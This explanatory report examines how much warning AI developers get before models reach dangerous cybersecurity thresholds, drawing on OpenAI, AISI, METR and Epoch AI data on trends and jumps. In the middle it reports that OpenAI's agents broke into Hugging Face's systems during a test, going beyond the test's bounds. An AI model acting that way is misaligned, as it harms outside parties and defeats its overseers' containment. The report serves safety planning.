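| Critical, cybersecurity | 7 August 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 25 days |

The December warning followed a steep rise in test scores. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% in August on an exercise in breaking into computer systems, and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI then began planning as if each new model could reach High. That policy makes OpenAI unlikely to miss the threshold, but it doesn't show when a model will reach it. The same proportional rise in the odds of success would also have taken the next score to about 96%, leaving the test little room to measure further progress.

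The 25 days before the Critical rating were not really a warning, because the model, Astra, already existed. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that a few days of tests on the upcoming model had led the company to conclude that it could not rule out Critical ability. The interval measures how long OpenAI took to confirm the ability rather than how far ahead it foresaw it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra then found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

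Advance notice matters most for this threshold, because the safeguards are required during development. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI expected to update its rules before any model reached Critical. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company was updating them after Astra had neared the threshold. OpenAI also delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened safeguards, so the warning had some effect even though it came late.

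Serious harm can also come from a model below the threshold. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, and OpenAI had not classified any earlier model as Critical. A warning based only on ability would have missed this incident, because the harm also depended on what the agents tried to do and how well OpenAI contained them.

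### When models outrun the trend

A trend across many models might give more notice than a test of the newest one. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates the length of task a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated this length was doubling every 8 months for cybersecurity tasks. By February 2026, the estimate was every 4.7 months. An eightfold increase would take two years at the first rate and 14 months at the second.

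The February estimate changed little when any one model was left out, with doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But the next two models AISI reported on, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, performed well above the trend. This kind of check can't show whether future models will follow a trend. AISI says its evidence doesn't show when AI will reach any particular threshold.

The tests were also becoming too easy. AISI had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. A model that could do only 80% of such tasks would still have about a one in four chance of completing all six, so the result is little help in judging how much further Mythos Preview's ability extends.

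METR has faced a similar problem with its own measure of software tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that METR added much longer tasks in its November update and found that the best models could complete tasks about a working week long, with the length doubling every 3.6 months. However, no model met the standard on work that requires judgement rather than an answer someone can check.

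That gap could make the trend give false alarms. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such tests overstate what AI can do in real work. In OpenAI's internal data, the length of task that AI could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. The objection is strongest for thresholds that depend on open-ended work, such as research, and weaker for cybersecurity, where it is often easy to check whether an attack worked.

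### Extrapolation or jumps?

Broad measures of AI progress have been fairly regular, so extrapolating them is a reasonable way to judge whether a threshold is likely to be one year away or five. Cunningham and colleagues note that the Epoch index has risen almost in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute (the amount of computing used to train a model) across many orders of magnitude. If Faisal's account is right, METR's trend has also continued on longer tasks.

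The case for expecting jumps comes from particular abilities, such as cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests, which mostly measure how well a model writes exploits. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. The next model could therefore have crossed a threshold that the trend placed six months away. A jump can also happen between two versions of the same model. An early version of Mythos Preview was close to GPT-5.5, while the version that partner companies received in April was much stronger.

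The evidence for a jump is less clear for finding flaws than for exploiting them. At 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws found was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models for this work, and Epoch AI points out that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with as much spending.

Both cases are partly right, and which one applies depends on how close the threshold is. A seven-month error matters little when the threshold is three years away, but it can leave no warning when the threshold is six months away.

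### How early the alarm should go off

A developer can allow for jumps by setting the alarm below the threshold, but it is difficult to choose how far below. OpenAI's framework uses a version of this approach. It sets test scores in advance that indicate a model may have reached a threshold, and work on safeguards should begin once a model seems likely to cross one.

Suppose safeguards take three months to build and the next model could be seven months ahead of the trend, as Mythos Preview was. The warning then has to come when capability is still ten months of normal progress below the threshold. If the model could be 13 months ahead, the top of Epoch AI's interval, the margin has to be 16 months.

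Such a wide margin would usually trigger the alarm long before the safeguards were needed. OpenAI went from its first model rated High in cybersecurity to its first rated Critical in about seven months. If progress had been steady, a margin of ten months below Critical would have triggered the alarm in November 2025, before the first High rating. Starting early does little harm if the safeguards are useful anyway, such as better protection of a company's own systems. Pausing development for ten months would be much harder to justify on the same evidence.

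The margin also has to cover ability that the tests fail to reveal. To compare models over time, AISI limits how much text a model can process and produce on each task. GPT-5.5 completed five of the six longest tasks with this limit, and completed the sixth on every attempt without it.
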